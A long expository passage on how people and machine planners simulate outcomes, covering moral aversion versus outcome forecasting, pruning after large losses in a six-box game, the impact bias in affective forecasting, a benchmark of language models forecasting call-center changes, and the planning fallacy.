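Cushman's 2013 theory attributes these findings to two systems: a model-based one that assigns value to outcomes, and a model-free one that assigns value to actions according to their past results. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will sometimes keep pressing it right after eating its fill, because the value has become attached to pressing itself. Similarly, a negative value attached to firing a gun at a face could remain when the gun is a replica.

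Presumably few of the volunteers in *Simulating Murder* had ever shot anyone, so this value cannot come only from personal experience. Cushman cites evidence that people also learn such values by watching others and by being told what happens.

The theory's main test case is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people approve of flipping a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but most disapprove of pushing one person off a footbridge to stop it. A system that values only outcomes treats the two cases alike, because both kill one person to save five. But people have often seen pushing lead to tears and punishment, and have rarely seen flipping a switch do so.

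Cushman extends the idea from movements to plans. To stop the trolley with someone's body, a person has to adopt "harm this person" as a step in the plan, and adopting such steps has usually gone badly. Diverting the trolley requires no such step, although someone still dies. The theory also helps explain why people judge poisoning someone more harshly than withholding an antidote. After bad experiences, the system in the brain seems to assign negative values mostly to what one did, and much less to what one failed to do.

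This cannot be the whole explanation. Cushman notes that aversion to sibling incest seems partly innate, and that people also use deliberate reasoning to follow explicit rules, such as a ban on lying.

### When the forecast is wrong

The two systems make different mistakes. Suppose that pushing the person off the footbridge would certainly kill them and stop the trolley. The person deciding believes the five workers will otherwise die, but they may in fact have time to step clear. If p is the probability that this belief is wrong, then:

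expected deaths if the person pushes = 1

expected deaths if the person holds back = 5 × (1 − p)

Someone who relies entirely on the forecast sets p to zero, expects to save a net four lives, and pushes. If the workers would have stepped clear, the push kills one person without saving anyone. Aversion to pushing prevents that death because it does not depend on the forecast. But when the forecast is right, the same aversion results in four more deaths than pushing would.

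On average, then, holding back is better here only if such forecasts are wrong more than 80% of the time. If the push would save two people instead of five, that threshold falls to 50%. The aversion is most useful when the predicted benefit is small or the forecaster is often wrong.

Forecasting protects people when the act itself triggers no aversion. Cushman and colleagues give two examples, signing an order for torture and pressing a button that releases a bomb. People haven't learned to associate moving a pen or a finger with someone crying, so only a forecast of the consequences can make them hesitate. If a bomber's map wrongly shows an empty building, neither aversion nor forecasting is likely to prevent the deaths.

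Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, tested whether people learn when to trust each approach. They take an example from the play *Terror*, in which a fighter pilot shoots down a hijacked airliner with 164 people aboard to save 70,000 in a stadium. The numbers seem to strongly favor shooting, but the passengers might have been about to overpower the hijacker.

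Their experiments involved 2,328 people. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas between following a moral rule and breaking it for a greater benefit, and read what happened after each choice. For one group, breaking the rule always turned out well. In the first experiment, the share choosing to break it rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last. For the other group, following the rule always turned out well, and the share breaking it fell from 56% to 44%.

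In the second experiment, the researchers also asked how people would feel about acts such as firing a prop gun. The two groups' answers barely differed (d = 0.06, p = 0.27), although their predictions about which choices would end well had come to differ. Perhaps aversion to violent acts changes more slowly than expectations do. If so, aversion would be a useful safeguard for someone whose harmful acts have turned out well a few times by chance. But 13 written stories may be too weak an experience to change aversion, and real violence might change it faster.

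Cushman's two systems correspond to algorithms that researchers first distinguished in machine learning, so a machine can have either or both. His theory implies that a machine choosing only by forecast outcomes will lack the protection that aversion to the act gives people. If its world model wrongly predicts that a shove will hurt no one, nothing else in the machine will deter it from shoving. RoboJEPA's arm lacks this protection because its planner does not penalize a movement for being a blow. A designer could add a fixed penalty for striking a person, whatever the model predicts. The penalty would still apply when the forecast was wrong, but it would also discourage the arm from knocking someone out of the path of a falling crate, and it would not prevent harmful movements that the designer had not listed.

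## People who stop planning at the first large loss

People who decide by forecasting consequences, rather than by aversion to the act, may still stop the forecast early. Even a plan of eight moves with two options at each has 256 versions. *Pruning* means dropping a branch of possible futures before following it to its end. In experiments, people are especially likely to prune a branch right after it reaches a large loss. This saves effort, but they miss whatever would have followed the loss.

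### A game with six boxes

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a computer screen. Each box led to two others, and each of these moves had a fixed result, which was a gain of 140 pence, a gain of 20, a loss of 20 or a large loss. The large loss was 70 pence for 15 players, 100 for 16 and 140 for the other 15. In each round, the computer put the player in a random box and set the number of moves, from two to eight, and the player tried to earn as much as possible in total. In half of the rounds, players had to enter the last two to four moves together, without seeing any results in between.

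Players first had to learn the map well enough to reach a target box in nine out of ten trials. They then played 24 practice rounds, and the researchers analyzed the next 24.

Suppose a player starts in box 3 with three moves to make. The first move leads either to box 4, at a cost of 20, or to box 6, at the cost of the large loss. Two more moves follow in each case, so there are eight sequences, four on each side. The best sequence on the first side goes from box 4 to box 2 and back to box 3. The best one on the other side goes from box 6 to box 1 and then to box 2, and its last move pays 140. For a player whose large loss is 70, the totals are:

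through the loss: −70 − 20 + 140 = +50

around the loss: −20 + 20 − 20 = −20

A player who stops thinking at box 6 skips nearly half of the work and gives up 70 pence. The cost of pruning depends on the group:

| Large loss | Total through the loss | Total around it | Cost of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +50 | −20 | 70 |
| 100 | +20 | −20 | 40 |
| 140 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

In the 140 group, pruning never cost anything from any box, because some equally good sequence always avoided the large losses.

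Players in that group reliably went around the loss in this example. Those in the 70 group readily went through it when the whole plan was three moves long, but tended to avoid it when it came later in a longer plan. For instance, a player who starts at box 1 with five moves can go to box 2 and then box 3, earning 140 − 20 = 120 pence, and then faces the same three-move choice. Going through the loss would bring the total to 170 pence, compared with 100 for going around it.

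### Modeling the players' choices

Players might avoid a large loss because they never consider what comes after it, because they don't plan that far ahead anyway, or because they hate losing. Huys and colleagues separated these explanations by fitting a series of computer models to the players' choices.

The first model looks all the way ahead, adding the result of each move to the value of the best sequence that could follow. It gave the higher value to the move the player made in 77% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

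The second model adds a fixed probability that the search stops after each move, and counts everything beyond that point as zero. It fitted the choices better than the first model, even after a penalty for its extra complexity, and far better than a model-free one that only stored values from past rounds.

The third model has two stopping probabilities, γS after a large loss and γG after any other result:

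value of a move = its result + (1 − x) × value of the best move after it

Here x is γS if the move brings the large loss, and γG otherwise. Written out for a whole path with results r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, this becomes:

value of a path = r₁ + (1 − x₁)r₂ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)r₃ + …

To see what the second probability does, take the estimates from a pilot study by Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, who used a version of the same game. Their players stopped with a probability of about 0.45 after a large loss and 0.20 otherwise. If a player in box 3 stopped with a probability of 0.20 after every move, the two paths would have these values:

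through the loss of 70: −70 + 0.8 × (−20) + 0.8 × 0.8 × 140 = +3.6

around it: −20 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.8 × (−20) = −16.8

The player would prefer to go through the loss. With the higher probability of stopping after it, the first value changes:

through the loss of 70: −70 + 0.55 × (−20) + 0.55 × 0.8 × 140 = −19.4

The path around the loss now looks slightly better, although it earns 70 pence less. The apparent difference is so small that the model would predict a nearly even split. Brinkmann's volunteers were playing on unfamiliar boards, and the trained players in the original experiment took this particular loss more readily.

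Adding the second stopping probability improved the fit again, but the model still did not account for one habit. From box 6, players could lose 20 by moving to box 1 and then gain 140 on the next move. They moved to box 1 more than 90% of the time when they had at least two moves left. With only one move left, they could no longer collect the 140, and moving to box 3 would have earned them 20, but they still moved to box 1 about 40% of the time. The fourth model therefore adds a learned attraction to boxes that have led to good results, whether or not there is time to benefit from them. It correctly predicted 91% of choices.

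Players' dislike of losses did not explain the pruning. A path with the results −20, −100 and +140 earns 20 in total, but a player who stops at the large loss values it at −120. A player who looks at the whole path would reach that value only if the loss of 100 felt like a loss of 240. When the researchers fitted a separate weight to each gain and loss, players seemed to weight the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, and adding a separate probability of stopping after the large loss still improved the fit.

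### Pruning where it costs money

Huys and colleagues call this pruning *Pavlovian*, meaning that a large loss triggers it as a reflex, whether or not pruning helps. They compare it to the behavior of pigeons, which keep pecking at a light that signals food even if every peck cancels the food.

The main evidence is that players did not adjust their pruning to how much money it cost them. Of the 46 players, 40 were more likely to stop planning after a large loss than after other results. The stopping probability did not differ detectably between the groups, although pruning cost nothing in the 140 group and a lot in the 70 group, so players in the 70 group lost the most money by avoiding large losses.

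Players in the 140 group were the least likely to choose a best sequence that contained a large loss. The fourth model reproduced this pattern with the same stopping probabilities in all three groups, because a loss of 140 makes a path less attractive than a loss of 70 does, even if the player is equally likely to look beyond either. The pattern therefore doesn't show that people prune less when pruning leads to worse results, which would be evidence against pruning being a reflex.

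This argument depends on finding no difference between groups of 15 or 16 people, and a comparison that small could easily miss a moderate difference. Each player also faced only one size of large loss, and the screen marked it with the same two minus signs in every group. Players may therefore have reacted to the worst result on the board, whatever its size. The experiment gives good evidence that people fail to adapt their pruning to a particular game, but weaker evidence that the size of a loss makes no difference.

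Seeing a better solution helps people only briefly. In the main experiment of Brinkmann and colleagues, 177 people played in chains, each watching the previous player's eight moves before choosing their own on the same board. In half of the chains, a program took the second player's place. It had the opposite bias, stopping its planning with a probability of 5% after a large loss and 50% otherwise. On boards where stopping at a large loss hurt scores, the players right after the program scored about 31 points more than the researchers would have expected without it. The next players gained about 13 points, which was not statistically significant, and later players gained nothing. Players did not know whether they were watching a person or a program, but they copied fewer moves from the program than from human players with equally good scores. In the chains without a program, players also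 copied less from solutions that contained more large losses.

### Depression

If people prune to keep unpleasant futures out of mind, pruning might affect their mood. Dayan and Huys proposed in 2008 that the brain chemical serotonin helps inhibit trains of thought that lead to something bad. On their theory, people prone to depression rely heavily on this inhibition. When their serotonin drops, they stop pruning, spend more time on bad futures and come to see the world as worse than it is. The theory predicts that people at risk of depression prune more than usual and that people who are depressed prune less.

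The 2012 experiment partly supported the first prediction. None of the volunteers had a psychiatric disorder, but those who reported more mild symptoms of depression were more likely to stop after a large loss (corrected p = 0.03), though not after other results. Huys and colleagues had also expected a link with neuroticism, an established risk factor for depression, but did not find one.

*A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) tested the second prediction with 30 unmedicated depressed people and 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned after large losses, and to about the same extent (p = 0.75). The data were almost four times as likely if there was no difference between the groups as if there was one. Among the depressed participants, symptom severity was unrelated to pruning. The researchers add that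 a 2015 follow-up to the original experiment had not found the link with mild symptoms either.

These participants had mild or moderate depression, and they played only the version with a loss of 140, where pruning does not lower the best total a player can reach. People with severe depression might still prune differently, or a difference might appear only when pruning does lower that total. But the only evidence for a link with mood is now one correlation in healthy people, which did not replicate.

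The pruning itself has replicated well. *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time* (2015), a commentary on that year's follow-up study, lists pruning among three strategies that people adopted without instruction.

The other two were splitting a long plan into shorter ones and reusing earlier solutions. *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* also found that a model with pruning fitted best, in a version of the task with a loss of 70, and that people with the disorder pruned more. Other results differed. In Faulkner's data, the best model did not need the learned attraction to boxes. When the model allowed for pruning, it estimated that players gave the large gain about three times as much weight as the large loss, the reverse of what loss aversion would predict.

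### Pruning as a sensible use of time

A planner with limited time has to skip some branches, and those that start with a large loss are often good ones to skip. Some algorithms skip only branches that are guaranteed to be worse than one they have already examined, but they need information that people rarely have. For example, a player in box 3 who knew only that no move earns more than 140 could not rule out any branch this way, because two more moves might still earn 280.

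Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, argue that pruning after large losses follows from weighing the benefit of further thought against its cost. Their simulated planner examines a path for a few steps and adds up the results. For everything beyond that point, it uses a stored value from past experience, which may be inaccurate. Before looking one step further along any path, it estimates what the extra step would be worth:

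value of looking further = expected value of the best choice after looking − value of the best choice now

The planner extends the path for which this value is highest, as long as it exceeds the value of the time it would take. If this isn't true of any path, the planner stops planning and acts.

In a simplified example, a safe plan is worth 0, and another begins with a loss of 70, followed by an equal chance of gaining or losing 100. Looking further will show whether the second plan is worth +30 or −170. Half the time the planner will switch to it and gain 30, so looking is worth 15 on average. If the first loss is 140 instead, the second plan is worth −40 at best. Looking further is then worth nothing because it can't change the decision, so a planner that values its time should prune the second plan, even if it has no feeling about the loss.

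In simulations of the six-box game, the planner pruned more often as the large loss grew, and less often when it had time to examine more branches. Like the human players, it was less likely to find the best sequence when that sequence was long or contained a large loss. It did better than people at short sequences. Sezener and colleagues suggest that people may stop before they have used all their available thinking time. But their example is the 140 group, where players could avoid the large loss without earning less, so those players may not have been making a mistake.

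The two accounts make different predictions for when the loss is smaller and pruning gives up more reward. A planner that weighs the value of information should look past the loss more often, while one that stops by reflex should keep stopping there. Sezener and colleagues read the 2012 results as showing that people prune more after larger losses. That matches the raw choices, but Huys's models explained those choices with the same probability of stopping in every group. Huys and colleagues also tried a model that, like Sezener's planner, uses a learned value for the part of the tree it skips. It fitted no better than a model that counts that part as zero.

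The evidence from this game somewhat favors the view that pruning is a reflex. But the reflex may itself approximate good planning while taking little computation, if large losses outside the laboratory seldom lead to larger gains. Faulkner and colleagues, including Huys, accept that pruning can be a rational use of limited resources. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, count Sezener's model among a fairly small number of attempts to derive human planning from the rational use of limited resources. Sezener and colleagues tested their model only in simulations and say direct experiments are needed to find out whether people plan this way. One such experiment could give the same person large losses of several sizes and track how far they look beyond each.

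The reason people prune determines whether the resulting errors are motivational or structural. If people prune because their thinking time is limited, any machine planner that uses its time efficiently should make similar errors.

### What lies beyond the loss

Whichever account is right, a planner that stops at a large loss and counts the rest as zero can miss something good that comes later, as the players in the 70 group did when they passed up the 140 pence. When the aim is to prevent harm, the planner might miss the only safe exit. For example, a person in a burning building might have to choose between a smoky staircase and a clear corridor. The stairs lead to fresh air after a few painful breaths, while the corridor is a dead end. If the person stops imagining the stairs at the first painful breath, they will choose the corridor.

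The planner can also miss a worse loss later on the same path. This does no harm if it rejects the path anyway, but it matters when every option looks bad. Suppose one option loses 90 in total, while another loses 70 and then a further 500. A planner that stops at the first large loss compares −90 with −70, chooses the second option and loses 570. The six-box game directly measured only the first kind of mistake. No single move in the game was worse than the large loss that triggered the pruning, so the second kind is inferred from the formula.

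### Planners that cut off bad rollouts

Some AI planning methods use a similar rule on purpose. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes one for active inference, the framework behind the simulated rat that looked ahead until it was confident where the food was. The planner scores each plan step by step and stops evaluating any plan whose score becomes much worse than the best plan's, giving it an arbitrarily low probability. The paper cites the finding that people stop at large losses and calls the rule biologically plausible. According to the paper, the rule greatly reduces the number of plans to evaluate in full, but is not enough by itself for very long plans.

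This rule compares plans with each other, so it would not reject every option when all of them start badly. It could still fail in the burning building, where the corridor looks much better than the stairs for the first few steps. The planner may drop the stairs before it discovers that the corridor is a dead end.

A robot's planner could instead end a rollout as soon as its world model predicts a violation of a safety rule, such as touching a person. The effect depends on how the designer scores the unfinished rollout. If the planner discards it, the robot may have no plan left when every option involves some violation. If every violation carries the same fixed penalty, a plan in which the robot brushes someone's sleeve scores no better than one in which it brushes the sleeve and then crushes the person's hand. A guardrail that relied on such rollouts would also miss any harm that follows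 the first violation.

These failures follow from the stopping rules, but neither the experiments with people nor Sezener's simulations show how often working planners would make them. To test this directly, researchers could put a planner in a simulated world where escaping a growing danger requires a minor violation, and compare a version that ends its rollouts at the violation with one that continues them to the end.

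## People who overestimate how much an event will change things

A person who keeps thinking a plan through after its first large loss can still misjudge how much that loss will matter. People usually know whether an event will make them feel better or worse, but they often expect it to change their mood more than it does. Some causes of this error depend on human emotion, while others should affect any simulator that works from limited information. In a recent test, language models made a similar error when forecasting changes at bank call centers, even though they weren't predicting feelings.

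### Predicting a feeling

*Affective forecasting* means predicting one's own future feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, divide a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People usually predict the first part correctly. In one study, college students competed for a hypothetical date. Every student who made a forecast expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing, and winners were in a better mood on average. But the forecasters overestimated how good or bad they would feel. In one version, the researchers offered what they described as a mood-enhancing herbal drug, and students who imagined losing chose a higher dose than students who had just lost.

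Overestimating how much an event will change things is called the impact bias, and it affects the valuation step of a simulation. It can protect people by making a danger look worse than it is, but it can also discourage them from protecting themselves. *Bias in Predicted and Remembered Emotion* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of genetic tests for a serious disease that doctors could do something about. People who expected to feel more devastated by bad news were less willing to get their results. In another study, women at high risk of breast cancer were more likely to refuse a drug that reduces the risk if they expected taking it to be stressful. Some of those who refused may have predicted their feelings correctly, but they never found out.

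### Life after a tenure decision

Assistant professors in the United States typically work for several years before their university decides whether to give them tenure, a permanent position. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to predict, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be if they got tenure and if they didn't. The researchers compared these predictions with the current happiness of 67 former assistant professors whose tenure had already been decided.

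| Time since the decision | Result | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | Tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| 1–5 years | No tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6–10 years | Tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| 6–10 years | No tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points over the first five years. The actual difference between the groups was about 0.5. Their forecasts for the next five years were accurate, so they knew the effect would fade but expected it to last longer than it did.

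Only seven people in the study had failed to get tenure in the previous five years. The forecasts and the reported results also came from different people. If those who most dread being without tenure work hardest to get it, the people who fail to get it may be the ones who mind least.

Another study by the same researchers avoids this problem by following individual voters in the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George W. Bush, rated their happiness at 5.00 as they left the polling station and expected it to be 4.07 a month after a defeat. A month after the election, they rated it at 5.33. This sample was also small, because the researchers reached only 25 of the 57 original voters by telephone.

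Richards's supporters also came to think better of Bush. Their average rating of how good a governor he would be rose from 2.93 to 3.60 before he took office, although they had predicted that it would not change. Gilbert and colleagues attribute such shifts to a "psychological immune system", their name for the many ways people reinterpret a bad event to make it less painful. A rejected applicant might decide, for example, that the committee was biased or that the job was dull. People are largely unaware of doing this, so they leave it out when they forecast their feelings. The researchers call this omission *immune neglect*.

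To test the idea, they told students that they had the worst of three personality types. They told some students that the judgment came from a computer program, which made it easy to dismiss, and others that it came from a team of skilled clinicians. If people foresaw their own recovery, they would expect to feel better after the computer's verdict than after the clinicians'. But across the laboratory experiments, forecasters did not distinguish between situations that made recovery easy and ones that made it hard.

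Immune neglect should affect only forecasts about bad events, because people have no need to recover from good ones. In the first three studies, the bias was much larger for bad events (an average effect of r ≈ 0.4) than for good ones (r between 0.02 and 0.12). But people sometimes overestimate how long they will enjoy something, so the bias must also have another cause.

### Football fans and a diary

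Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues proposed in *Focalism* (2000) that people imagine an event as if nothing else would be happening. A fan who pictures the day after a victory thinks about the victory and leaves out the laundry, the chemistry homework and lunch with a friend. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe focalism as people overestimating how much they will think about the event and underestimating how much other events will affect their thoughts and feelings.

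The effect on a forecast can be written roughly as:

average change in mood = share of time spent thinking about the event × change in mood while thinking about it

Suppose a win raises a fan's mood by 2 points while she is thinking about it. If she thinks about it for 5% of the next day, her average mood that day rises by 0.1 points. If she expects to think about it for 70% of the day, she will predict a rise of 1.4 points, even though she is right about how good the win feels.

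Two months before a game, Wilson and colleagues asked 27 fans at the University of Virginia to predict their general happiness on a nine-point scale. Some of the fans first filled out a "diary" of a day soon after the game, estimating how many hours they would spend on activities such as classes, studying and meals. They believed it belonged to a different study. Virginia won, and the fans rated their happiness the next day. The average changes from their original happiness were:

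| Group | Predicted change | Actual change | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diary | +1.43 | −0.14 | 1.57 |
| Diary | +0.08 | −0.54 | 0.62 |

The diary reduced the error by more than half, but with so few fans, the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.10). The evidence that a diary makes forecasts less extreme is stronger, because that effect also appeared in a group of 88 fans and in forecasts about imaginary national events.

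One of those events was a space shuttle accident. A diary that listed only neutral activities, such as cooking, made people's forecasts less extreme by about as much as one that included fun and unpleasant activities. This suggests that the diary works by reminding people that they will be busy, whether or not the other activities cheer them up. The researchers also asked a separate group of fans what they had been thinking about on the Monday or Tuesday after a game. Only 3 of the 283 answers mentioned the game.

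### The dispute over the questions

Forecasters in these studies knew which event the researchers were asking about, while those who later reported their happiness usually had no reminder of it. Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that this difference produces much of the apparent bias. When a researcher asks a fan how happy she will be "in general" after a win, she may think the question is about how happy the win will make her. She could then accurately answer a question that the researcher did not intend to ask.

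People accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about Barack Obama's election in 2008, but they overestimated its effect on their feelings in general. Students who predicted their reactions to an exam grade showed the same pattern.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 with *The impact bias is alive and well*. They had already considered a version of the objection in the 1998 and 2000 studies. In their view, a person who forgets that she will soon be thinking about other things is making a real error, called focalism. They also had results that a misread question could not easily explain. In one experiment, people predicted how unhappy they would be immediately after failing to get a desirable job and ten minutes later. They were less unhappy than predicted both times, although the rejection must still have been on their minds. In another study, the researchers reminded voters of the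 1996 presidential election before asking how happy they were, and the voters' earlier forecasts still proved too extreme.

The formula above shows why both sides can be partly right. The fan who expects to think about the game for 70% of the next day is right about the strength of her feelings but wrong about her general mood, as Levine's participants were. The two sides disagree about whether she really expects to think about the game that much. The diary experiments suggest she does. Fans who had filled out a diary also gave lower answers when the researchers asked directly how much they would think about the game, which a misunderstanding about the word "happy" would not explain.

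Later research supports a narrower version of the impact bias. In the 2018 review, Levine and colleagues conclude that people often predict the intensity of an emotion well, and overestimate most consistently when their forecast includes how long the emotion will last or what their overall mood will be. In one study, people accurately predicted how sad, fearful and angry they would feel about the September 11 attacks one, two or seven years later. The review comes from one side of the dispute, but it draws on work by several other research groups.

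People also sometimes underestimate how strongly they will feel. They overestimated how happy a large surprise prize would make them, and underestimated how happy they would be with a small prize they were expecting. So a forecaster cannot correct for the impact bias by scaling down every prediction. But for many decisions, overall mood is what matters, and the evidence that people overestimate events' lasting effects on it has held up fairly well.

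### Five sources of error

Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Why the Brain Talks to Itself*, trace errors in emotional forecasts to five sources. According to the summary in *How the brain talks to itself*, the event that a person imagines differs from the real one in these ways:

- It draws on memories that are not representative of the coming event.
- It omits incidental features that will affect how the event feels.
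- It emphasizes the early moments, when emotions are likely to be strongest.
- It involves comparisons that people do not make during the real experience.
- The person imagines it in a different context from the one in which it will happen.

**Unrepresentative memories.** In 2005, Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson asked some subway passengers to recall a time they had missed a train and others to recall the *worst* time. The two groups tended to describe equally bad experiences. Relying on such a memory makes missing the next train seem worse than it is likely to be. Any simulator that learns from an unrepresentative sample can make this kind of error, but the direction of the error depends on how it got the sample. People easily recall intense experiences, while a robot's training data may include too few failures.

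The fans in the football study left the rest of the day out of their forecasts. A machine's model of the world also has to leave things out, and its forecasts will be wrong whenever those things affect the outcome.

Levine and colleagues cite a study in which both laypeople and rehabilitation specialists overestimated how long people would suffer after an injury, judging by earlier research on how people adapt. A planner would make the same mistake if its rollouts covered only the early moments after the injury and left out the recovery. Longer rollouts would help only if the model had learned how people recover. Immune neglect is a human error that arises because people fail to notice their own rationalizing, but a machine trained on years of records of people's moods might learn about their recovery.

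**Comparisons.** In experiments by Morewedge and colleagues (2010), people expected to enjoy potato chips more if the other food on the table was sardines than if it was chocolate. When people ate the chips, the other food made little difference. A machine can also value an outcome differently depending on what it compares it with. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked language models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted the ratings with curves of this form:

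strength of feeling = β × amount^ρ

If ρ is 1, ten times as much money produces ten times as strong a feeling. When the two models the researchers studied most closely rated each amount in a separate prompt, ρ was about 0.16 to 0.20, so ten times as much money raised the rating by only about 45% to 60%. When the same models rated all the amounts together, ρ was 0.87 to 0.98, so the ratings were nearly proportional to the money.

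The study shows that other content in the prompt can greatly change how a language model values an outcome. It does not test whether the models forecast feelings accurately, because they rated the outcomes in the first person and had no later experience to compare with the ratings. These ratings may have little effect on what a model does, since they did not reliably explain its choices better than the amounts of money did.

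In one study that Levine and colleagues describe, people predicted in January how they would feel in February if their relationship ended before then. Those whose relationships did end had overestimated their distress on February 7, an ordinary day, but underestimated it on Valentine's Day. A machine can make a similar mistake when it learns under one set of conditions and makes predictions about another. But it has no equivalent of hunger, which makes the idea of eating cake tomorrow more appealing to people.

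Omitted features and unrepresentative samples are therefore structural errors. The other three errors are partly structural and partly come from human emotion. People may also have a motive to exaggerate, which is not on the list. To get herself to study instead of going to a party, a student might tell herself that failing algebra would ruin her life. Levine and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated their future feelings more when they could still influence the outcome. Those whom the researchers led to overestimate tried harder to pass a memory test.

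### Asking someone who has already been there

If imagination leaves so much out, another person's experience may be a better guide. Gilbert and colleagues tested this in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009) by asking women to predict how much they would enjoy a short date with a man. Some saw his photograph and a personal profile. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their predictions were more accurate. According to Dartmouth's summary of a lecture, Gilbert said that people who ask others make half as much error as people who simulate the event, even when those simulating it have plenty of background information.

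The other woman's rating came from a real date, so it reflected the awkward pauses and background noise that a person imagining the date might leave out. It also reflected her own tastes, so the method works only because people's tastes are more alike than they tend to think. The method cannot help with a harm that nobody has experienced yet, or that no victim survived to describe. In those cases people have to simulate, which Gilbert said is still better than guessing at random.

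### Language models and the call center

If leaving things out is enough to make a forecaster exaggerate, machines should sometimes exaggerate too, even about events that involve no feelings. Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, asked ten language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to predict how changes would affect the call centers of 14 fictional banks. The changes included cutting staff, coaching employees and using an AI voice agent to answer calls. A simulator based on real call records then ran the same calls with and without each change:

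effect of a change = average of (outcome with the change − outcome without it)

Real managers never see both outcomes, so this comparison gives the forecasts an unusually clear standard.

On average, every model correctly predicted the direction of every effect. Some directions were not obvious. Coaching, for example, increased the number of callers who hung up, because it took employees off the phones. But all the models overstated the size of the same three effects:

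| Change | Effect | Models' average forecasts | Effect in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance for staff | Less time spent on each call | 9.0–12.6 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
| Callbacks for people on hold | Shorter average wait | 1.1–5.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| AI voice agent | More repeat contacts | 0.46–0.58 percentage points | 0.10 percentage points |

These forecasts got the direction right but the size too large, as in the dating game. This was not a general tendency, since the models forecast at least 30 combinations of change and outcome for each bank, and Siddiqui and Perera report this shared exaggeration for only three. The most extreme callback forecast was 27 times too high but off by only about five seconds. The simulator's call records date from 1999 to 2003, so it had to rely on assumptions about AI tools, and a forecast that was too high for the simulator might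 have been right for a real bank.

Siddiqui and Perera suggest that the models may have trusted vendors' exaggerated claims. Each bank's documents included a note from a company selling voice agents, and the models could buy reference figures for any change. These figures overstated the true effect by up to about six times. The researchers have not tested this explanation by removing the vendor materials. They point out that it fits the two exaggerated benefits better than the rise in repeat contacts, a drawback that a vendor would have no reason to inflate.

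Other details in the study also suggest that the vendor's figures do not explain all of the errors, though they may have contributed. The vendor claimed that the calls left for employees would be 30% shorter, but every model correctly predicted that they would take longer, so the models did not simply adopt the vendor's claims. Claude Haiku 5.5 bought almost no evidence and still overstated all three effects. And a sixfold exaggeration would not be enough to produce the highest callback forecasts.

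An error like focalism could explain more. The average effect of a change depends on how many calls it touches:

average effect = share of calls affected × effect on each affected call

The banks offered callbacks only when the expected wait was over five minutes. At one bank, under a plan Astra proposed, the average wait was 38 seconds, so few callers would have qualified. Suppose a callback saves a caller 60 seconds. If one caller in 300 gets one, the average wait falls by 0.2 seconds. A model that predicts callbacks for one caller in 20 will overestimate the reduction as 3 seconds, just as the football fan overestimated how much of her day the game would occupy.

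The same reasoning could apply to the voice agent, which handled only some of the calls. AI assistance went to all the staff, so the models could hardly overestimate the share of calls it affected, and they overstated its effect the least, by between 5% and 47%. That fits focalism, but three effects are too few to establish a pattern. The models may also have learned from text that mostly describes changes with dramatic results, since people seldom write about a new phone system that made no difference. This would be similar to people remembering the worst train they missed.

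Optimism does not explain the whole pattern either. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own projects to go unusually well, would lead a forecaster to underestimate the problems a voice agent causes, but the models overestimated one of them.

Researchers could compare these explanations by giving the models a version of the football diary, in which a model estimates how many calls the change would leave unaffected before it forecasts the effect. If the model then predicted smaller effects and was more accurate with the vendor materials still present, that would favor focalism. If only removing the materials helped, that would favor the vendor explanation.

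A forecaster who exaggerates effects could also be too eager to intervene. At two of the banks, none of the available plans reliably did better than changing nothing, but no model explicitly recommended keeping things as they were. Gemini 3.8 Flash submitted plans that changed nothing in three of its four runs at those banks, but it did the same in most of its other runs, including many at banks where a change would have helped.

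## Optimism about plans, in people and in language models

The language models in the call-center study exaggerated a drawback as well as some benefits. People err more consistently toward optimism when they forecast their own plans. Because of the *planning fallacy*, they expect to finish sooner or do better than people with similar plans usually have. The closely related *optimism bias* is the tendency to predict good outcomes more often than they occur. Both make simulation a weaker protection against harm, because someone who pictures a plan going smoothly does not picture the accidents that could happen. Researchers have recently begun asking AI agents to forecast their own work and scoring the forecasts, which can show whether they make the same error.

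### Late theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "planning fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students how long they would take to finish their senior theses. The averages were:

| Estimate or result | Days |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Students' prediction | 33.9 |
| If everything went as poorly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished their theses in the time they had predicted. The average thesis took a week longer than the students' average worst-case estimate. In a later study of academic projects, 45% of students finished by the date they had said they were 99% sure to meet.

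People make this error even when they remember their record accurately. Canadian taxpayers in one survey mailed their tax forms about a week later than they had predicted. They knew how late they had been in earlier years but expected to be quicker this time.

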